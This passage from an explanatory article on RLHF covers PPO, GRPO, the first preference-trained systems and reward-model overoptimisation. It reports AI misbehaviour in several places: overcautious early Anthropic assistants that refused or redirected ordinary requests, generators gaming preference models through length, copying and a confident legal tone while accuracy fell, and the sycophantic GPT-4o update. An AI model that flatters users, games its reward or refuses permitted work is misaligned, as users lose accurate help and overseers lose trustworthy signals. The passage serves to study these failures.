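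Clipping is a soft limit, because updates driven by other tokens can still push q outside the range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation, requiring little computation, to a strict limit on how far each update can move the generator. Clipping has no effect on the first update after a batch of answers arrives, when every q is exactly 1, but it matters in later updates. Ouyang and colleagues made eight updates in one pass through each batch, while Stiennon and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues went through each batch four times.

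Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an untrained robot scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training without any limit averaged −0.39, because one task went badly wrong. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative, a KL penalty on each update, averaged 0.74. These results are good evidence that some limit is needed, but weak evidence about which limit is best for language models, because the networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

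Clipping doesn't replace the KL penalty in the reward. Clipping compares the generator only with its own version at the start of the current batch, so thousands of small updates can still add up to a large change. Only the penalty discourages that, because it compares the generator with the reference model from before reinforcement learning began.

### The four networks

PPO with a separate value network needs four networks at once. For the largest version of InstructGPT they were:

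| Network | Starts from | Updated during reinforcement learning? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Supervised fine-tuned model | Yes | 175 billion |
| Value network | Preference model | Yes | 6 billion |
| Preference model | Earlier training on human rankings | No | 6 billion |
| Reference model | Same weights as the generator | No | 175 billion |

The generator and the preference model exchange only text and a score, so the method itself doesn't require them to be the same size.

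### Mixing in pretraining text

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made InstructGPT worse at other things. Early PPO versions did less well than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text to the objective:

objective = average reward + γ × average log P_trained(pretraining text)

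They set γ to 27.8 and used about 2 million pretraining examples, eight times the number of answers. For each group of answers, the program computed one adjustment using PPO and another to improve prediction of the pretraining text, then applied both together.

The mix reduced the losses in performance on every test and had little effect on labellers' preferences. The resulting model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the test of common-sense reasoning, but still did worse on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD.

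Ouyang and colleagues also tried increasing β, but this lowered the preference model's score considerably and still didn't restore performance on the two reading comprehension tests. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely explanation is that the KL penalty measures change only on answers to the training prompts, so a generator can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still lose abilities they rarely require. Pretraining text covers far more subjects and kinds of writing than the prompts do.

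### GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

A value network takes up memory and can be hard to train. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) attributes the difficulty to language-model rewards usually arriving only at the last token, when the network must estimate a value for every earlier token too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of PPO without a value network.

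In GRPO, the generator writes several answers to the same prompt, and the preference model scores each one. The average score of the group takes the place of the value network's prediction:

advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.2. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Lambert explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In the example of Australia's capital, "It", "is" and "Canberra" would get equal credit, and only the comparison with answers naming Sydney would distinguish "Canberra" from the other words. This is one reason to generate more answers per prompt than PPO needs.

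The update still uses PPO's clipping. The KL penalty is usually subtracted as a separate term in the objective instead of being included in the reward.

*Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) points out that GRPO suits preference models because they also learn by comparing answers to the same prompt. When GRPO subtracts the group average, it removes any constant that the preference model added to all its scores for that prompt. PPO relies on the value network to learn such constants.

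However, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO train on a difference that may be noise as strongly as on a large and reliable one. For example, four answers that score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, even though the preference model predicts that people would choose the 1.05 answer over the 1.00 answer only 51% of the time. The optimum derived earlier also doesn't apply exactly, because it depends on the actual size of the scores.

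GRPO also works with an automatic check instead of a preference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version where a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others each get −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group affects learning only through the KL term.

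Researchers disagree about whether to keep that penalty. *DeepDiver* (2025), which trains models to search the web, keeps it to stabilise training. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which works on maths problems, omits it and takes its reward from a rule-based checker. Omitting the penalty makes more sense there than with a preference model, because a reliable checker doesn't become less accurate when answers look unusual. Without the penalty, there is also no need for a reference model, so the generator is the only one of PPO's four networks that remains. These papers show that GRPO is currently used for maths and search, but they don't establish which algorithm the large AI companies use to train on human preferences.

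### What happened when the reward changed sign

The training loop does not check whether the reward makes sense. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a code change reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a generator to write positive continuations. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the process trained the generator to produce the lowest-scoring text while staying close to natural language.

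This was so damaging because, with the score reversed and the penalty still working, the optimal generator gives each answer a probability proportional to P_reference(y) × e^(−r(y)/β). In the earlier example with β at 0.5, answer B would fall from 10% to 1.5%, although people prefer it. More generally, training would favour fluent text that the preference model scored as low as possible.

Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the preference model correctly learned to score it very low. But a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the algorithm trained the generator to produce the text that the preference model scored lowest. The generator soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

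The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run that is going wrong, as a worker at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

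## How well did the first systems work?

Three teams at OpenAI and one at Anthropic built the best-known early systems between 2019 and 2022. They measured success mainly by win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred a system's answer to another source's answer to the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means that neither source is better. The win rates were high, but in the earliest system labellers were partly rewarding the wrong thing.

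### Happy endings and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one set of experiments, they trained it to continue passages from novels with either a happy tone or vivid physical description. After training on 5,000 human choices for each style, the tuned model beat the untuned one 88% of the time on happy tone and 86% on description. Collecting 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference.

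The researchers also trained a generator without human choices, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. Labellers preferred the output of the generator trained on human choices 77% of the time, so those choices contained information about happy stories that the product reviews lacked.

Summarising was harder. The generator for this task went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on example summaries. After 60,000 labels, its summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. However, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary beat the trained generator in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

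One reason labellers rewarded copying is that a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each generator:

| Generator | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries | Copying generator's win rate against it (Reddit, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96%, 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97%, 80% |
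| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80%, 74% |
| Reinforcement learning only (the copying generator) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – |

Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions didn't mention copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate. Labellers therefore chose them, and training made copying more common.

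Labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy only partly explains. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers favoured copying because it is much quicker to see that a sentence appears in the article than to check a paraphrase. Labels arrived continuously while the generator trained, which made it difficult to catch these labellers in time.

For news, labellers may also have preferred copied sentences because the human summaries were flawed. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 143 comparisons between the opening sentences of news articles and the human summaries. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the opening sentences far higher. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 omitted a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article, probably because news sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.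 This explanation doesn't apply to Reddit, where Stiennon and colleagues' own labellers gave copied sentences poor ratings.

### Summaries after closer work with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues began sending comparisons to labellers in large batches and retraining their models between batches, which left time to check the labels. During paid training, the researchers explained some of their own choices to new labellers, and they kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They instructed labellers to judge a summary mainly by whether it captured the essence of the post. On a sample of comparisons, labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

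The new generators didn't copy wholesale, but better labelling may not be the only reason. Stiennon and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a generator already trained on example summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues did this, whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, even with the old labelling process. Neither team separated the effect of better labelling from the effect of starting with a trained summarizer.

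The final preference models were trained on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter generator trained against these models beat the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised generator ten times its size. A generator that imitated the authors perfectly would win 50% of the time, so reinforcement learning had made the smaller generator's summaries better than the examples it learned from. Those examples were fairly easy to improve on, since Reddit users had written them casually.

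Part of the gain came from length. The trained generators wrote longer summaries than the Reddit authors, and labellers tended to prefer longer summaries because they covered more of the post. After a statistical adjustment for length, the trained generators' win rates fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Length also accounted for about a third of that generator's lead over a supervised one of the same size.

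The preference model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the model scored the improved versions higher. When an edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was much better at detecting errors about who did what. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

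Labellers also rated summaries from one to seven. They gave the top overall rating to 45% of summaries from the larger trained generator, compared with 20% from its supervised counterpart and 23% from the Reddit authors. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they included.

The improvement carried over to news articles, although the generator had trained only on Reddit. Its news summaries were almost as good as those from a generator of the same size fine-tuned on news, despite being about half as long. But training took a lot of compute and labour, with about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger generator and thousands of hours of labelling.

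### InstructGPT and a much larger GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. About 46% of the prompts were requests to write a piece of text, 11% were requests for ideas and only 4% were requests for a summary. For the main tests, the team used prompts from customers whose data hadn't gone into training.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This partly compares a model that answers requests with one that continues text. A fairer baseline was GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix containing examples that lead it to follow instructions. Two researchers spent an hour each searching for good prefixes, and the team used the one with the highest preference-model score. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

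Labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, over a hundred times as many. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

The small model won because it was much better at doing what the prompt asked, not because it was more knowledgeable than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful and informative than GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

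InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) in tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising. But it still tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state.

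When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But because it followed instructions more reliably, it was also much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. The team had told labellers to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training, and hadn't trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

Ouyang and colleagues call the losses on public tests described in the previous section an "alignment tax." Mixing in pretraining text reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

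### Anthropic's assistant and the pull between two aims

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Their main generator had 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Training treated the less harmful reply as the preferred one.

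The team collected the comparisons in three rounds, using a better assistant each time:

| Assistant in the conversation | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generator, before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting generator with best-of-n sampling, usually best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Generators after reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

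The two aims conflicted in the preference models themselves. A model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense for a request such as the bank robbery, where the more useful reply is also the more harmful one. Preference models trained on a mixture could do well on both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions.

Even when trained on mixed data, the early generators were too cautious. Many recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think refusal was easier to learn than helpfulness, because a generator that detects a harmful request can score well by replying "I can't answer that." The generators' harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range.

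The way the team collected the harmlessness data made this worse. Because crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful reply, the conversations became steadily more harmful and contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. The preference model learned what to avoid, but little about how an assistant might explain its objection or talk someone out of a bad plan. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future work, they recommend having crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request.

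The final assistant was helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful replies than one trained only for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes the version trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness as significantly more harmless. The trade-off between the two therefore came partly from the training data, although some requests will always force a choice.

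For the last round of comparisons, Bai and colleagues retrained the preference models and generators roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to earlier versions, but it had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. To isolate the effect of the fresh data, the team trained two generators for helpfulness with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used comparisons only from the first round, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second generator.

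Unlike InstructGPT, Anthropic's larger generators improved on most public tests after reinforcement learning, including HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which InstructGPT's scores had at first fallen. Anthropic's smaller generators got worse. The two teams used different models, data and training settings, so it isn't clear why their results differ, but Anthropic's results show that the method doesn't always reduce general ability.

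### What the preference model added to supervised fine-tuning

The gains over an untuned model combine the effects of several stages. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that a good few-shot prompt improved on plain GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning improved on the prompt, and reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the largest supervised model about 73% of the time.

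That figure may understate the preference model's contribution, because the team had also used preference-model scores to choose which version of the supervised model to keep. The supervised baseline had therefore already benefited from human comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues' results for summaries were less impressive. They did not directly compare their supervised model with the version further trained by reinforcement learning, but labellers compared each with the first three sentences of the text. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 3% to 25% on Reddit and from 11% to 15% on news. Accuracy hardly changed, with three more accurate summaries out of 30 on Reddit and one more on news.

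Anthropic's system shows that a team can skip supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. Bai and colleagues instead used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as it would if prompted with example conversations. They consider this much closer to prompting than to supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the improvement from human feedback therefore came through the preference model.

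These results don't prove that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than written answers, because the OpenAI teams didn't run the control mentioned earlier, in which labellers would put the same effort into writing answers for the supervised generator.

The quality of the written answers matters. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the model fine-tuned on answers to about 13,000 suitable prompts. Fine-tuning on a larger set of carefully written answers might have narrowed the gap with InstructGPT, but the experiments don't show by how much.

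### Who judged the results

In all four systems, the people who judged the results came from the same pool as those who supplied the training comparisons, or a very similar one. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because good results then show that the generator has learned to please the labellers, but not that the labellers' choices capture what matters. For example, their copying generator beat human-written summaries on Reddit 96% of the time.

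Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this with the separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of particular labellers. But both groups came through the same hiring companies, and they had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted, because those customers didn't judge the answers.

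Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers on which reply was better only about 63% of the time. They had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but hadn't expected them to check facts thoroughly. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Win rates based on the same crowdworkers' choices couldn't reveal that problem.

Bai and colleagues also tested their preference models on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models chose the better answer 86% of the time, but the three confident mistakes all involved honesty. The worst was on a question about how a US presidential election works. The models strongly favoured a fluent but false answer over one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The false answer gave the total number of electors as 270 instead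 of 538. The researchers had written it themselves, so its unfamiliar style may have contributed to the mistake.

Tests with fixed answers don't depend on labellers' taste. Reinforcement learning improved the scores of Anthropic's larger language models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size.

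## What happens when the generator is optimised too hard against the preference model?

As reinforcement learning raises the scores that the preference model gives the generator's answers, people at first like the answers more. If training goes on long enough, the scores keep rising but the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

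### How training finds the preference model's mistakes

The preference model learns from answers that the generator wrote before reinforcement learning. Even on answers like these, it rates some too high and others too low. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both favour answers with high scores, which can be good or overrated. Overrated answers are therefore more common among the selected answers than among all the answers the generator writes.

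Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. Then

expected quality = score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3.2. The shortfall grows with the score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues point out that random error of this kind can't make quality fall.

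Quality falls only if the preference model's errors get worse as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the preference model learns that length is good, and its training data has no examples where the longer answer is worse. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer than any that people compared, and the score keeps rising after the extra text has stopped helping.

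Gao and colleagues also print a riddle that shows selection at work: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small preference model picked the best of n answers, and a much larger model judged the picks:

| Answers sampled | Answer picked | Preference model's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
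| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In one example, the generator produces the right answer within ten attempts, and the preference model picks it. Within a hundred attempts, the generator also produces a wrong answer that the preference model badly overrates. Scores vary erratically on a single question, and the trend is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

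### What people thought of over-optimised summaries

To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of generators against an early version of their preference model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the reference model than others. Human labellers then compared each generator's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers' preferences fell increasingly below what the preference model predicted. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, and people tended to like summaries less when the model predicted a higher preference for them. One heavily optimised generator reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the team's final generators.

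When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to maximise ROUGE, a formula-based measure, summary quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their preference models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised generators, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from generators trained on human feedback. The preference models still agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from the feedback-trained generators.

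### Replacing people with a larger model

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a simulated judge, the 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised generators against the small models and measured quality with the gold model.

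They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and its starting point. They set the scale so that the starting generator's answers averaged 0 and the gold scores had a standard deviation of 1. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Both values depend on the preference model and the method.

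For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration:

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the sampled answer that the preference model scores highest improves quality up to about 150 samples. Quality then falls. With 22,000 samples it is no better than with six, and with 24 million the gain over a single answer is gone.

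For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks when log d = α/β − 1, where it equals β × d. With the illustrative values α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, with a gold score of 0.9. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples. When they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, the formula predicted the new results well.

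It takes far more KL divergence to improve the answers, or to make them worse, with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling, so a divergence of 10 is large for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning. The two methods look more similar when compared at the same preference-model score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

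Larger preference models were harder to over-optimise. For best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the preference model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as size increased. A small fall in β can matter a lot. In the example above, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 35 and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.07.

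More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000. Below that, preference models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. A model that always guessed would have a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought this to 0.686, four passes through the same comparisons brought it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

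Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one after repeating the experiment with newer models. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and their preference models, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score achieved with each preference model.

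The peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. The same pattern held when added noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest preference model, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how far to move the generator. In their theory, the best KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 units. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, but did not run reinforcement learning itself.

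The generator's size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same preference model. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between its preference-model score and its gold score was almost the same. These results don't suggest that the larger generator was better at exploiting the preference model's mistakes, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

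Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it raised the preference-model score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of ending the run early, because it made the generator stop moving away from its starting model sooner. A penalty of the right strength can still keep the generator from going past the peak in gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that their result for the penalty may depend heavily on their training settings.

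### What a simulated judge leaves out

In the riddle, the gold model scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". It rated the pick from 30,000 answers the best of all, although a person would call that answer wrong. Gao and colleagues' experiments measure how far small preference models depart from the larger gold model, so they cannot detect mistakes that both make. Such shared mistakes are likely, because all the models used the GPT-3 architecture and the small ones learned from the gold model's labels.

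Labellers' mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only looks right, are also missing. For both reasons, real overoptimisation could be worse than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also think their generators were too weak to deliberately manipulate a preference model, and advise against extrapolating their results to generators that could.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a preference model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The model still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who show that quality under best-of-n and similar methods can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the preference model's errors.

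### Overoptimisation in newer models

The rise and fall has reappeared in language models released since 2025. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. The reward came from a generative judge, a copy of the model being trained that wrote an assessment and then gave a score. A stronger Claude model measured true quality in place of a human expert.

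The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. The turning point varied a lot between runs, so a developer couldn't safely reuse a stopping point from an earlier one. Training directly on the expert's scores showed that gains of 39 points were possible for the stories and 18 for the research plans. Training on the weaker judge's scores achieved only 8% and 39% of those gains, respectively, before quality started to drop.

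*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions unlike those in training, the measure of true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the score being optimised kept rising to 72%. On science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A preference model that is more accurate on held-out comparisons isn't necessarily safer to train against. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that preference models with equal held-out loss are equally robust. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which generative judges that reasoned before answering did better on held-out tests than judges that gave only a verdict. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a generator was trained against them.

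### Length and a confident tone

Over-optimised generators tend to write answers with features that accompanied quality in the training comparisons and are easy to produce in excess. Length is the best-documented of these features. One example is the length bias already described in Stiennon and colleagues' preference model. Gao and colleagues also report that generators trained in the InstructGPT setting sometimes wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites a case in which PPO more than doubled the average length of a generator's answers.

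An authoritative tone is harder for readers to discount. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions using GRPO, with an imperfect proxy for correctness as the reward. After training, the model's answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Their score for sounding confident and lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes.

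Accuracy began to fall early in training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. A lawyer checking the citations would notice the errors, but a reader judging by tone would think the answers had improved.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure in a deployed product involved flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

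OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI notes that such ratings can favour agreeable responses. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had admitted that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

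OpenAI didn't blame the thumbs ratings alone, and said only that each change may have contributed. It didn't say what the primary signal was or use the word overoptimisation. The case fits the pattern of a measured reward rising while something people care about declines, but OpenAI published no curve showing that further training made the answers worse.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

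The users' approval suggests that the main problem was what the ratings measured. A reward model could have predicted those ratings perfectly and still rewarded flattery, because people often enjoy an agreeable answer when they read it. More thumbs ratings would have repeated the error, so OpenAI would have needed a different kind of judgement, such as the expert testers'.

### Labelling fresh answers

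When the preference model's predictions are wrong, the main remedy is to keep collecting labels on the current generator's answers and retraining the preference model on them. Answers that the preference model scores too highly then appear in the comparisons, where labellers can reject them.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this online labelling with offline labelling, in which every comparison comes from the original generator. For summaries, both versions used 60,000 labels. The online version's win rate on Reddit posts is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table of results, which also lists 65% for news articles. The offline version often wrote inaccurate summaries.

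Even the lower figure may be partly due to chance. In the same table, the Reddit generator trained with 60,000 online labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests results varied a lot between runs. Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison at Anthropic is stronger evidence that fresh labels help.

Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting new labels during training made little difference when they trained for style. The online version won 50% of comparisons with the offline version on happy tone and 52% on vivid description. They suggest this may be because the style tasks need very little data. A pretrained model can learn to recognise a happy sentence from a few examples, and may still recognise one after the generator has changed.

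Online labelling was also hard to run because labelling, preference-model training and reinforcement learning all had to work at the same time, and a bug in any of them stopped the whole system. The researchers often had to switch back to offline labelling to find a fault. Careless labellers were hard to catch in time, so Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches between full runs of reinforcement learning, as Stiennon and colleagues later did.

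### How much each round adds

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning roughly predicts how much the batches help. If a generator covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new preference model for each, its gold score ends up β × d × log k higher than it would after a single round. In the earlier example, with β at 0.2 and d at 4.5, a second round adds 0.62, a third adds 0.36 and a fourth adds 0.26. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Retraining doesn't remove the shortfall from random error, because each new preference model has random error too.

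Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. The preference models became more robust with each round, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new preference model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

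Starting each new round from the supervised model was reliable, but it discards the progress made in earlier rounds. Continuing from a later generator keeps that progress, but a generator that had over-optimised early often failed to recover. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, which is a reason to relabel before quality starts to fall.

In their own test of retraining, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the weaker judge at regular intervals on the expert's written assessments of new answers. For the stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than training directly on the expert's scores, and the full gain with 3 times fewer. For the research plans, it achieved the full gain with 10 times fewer.

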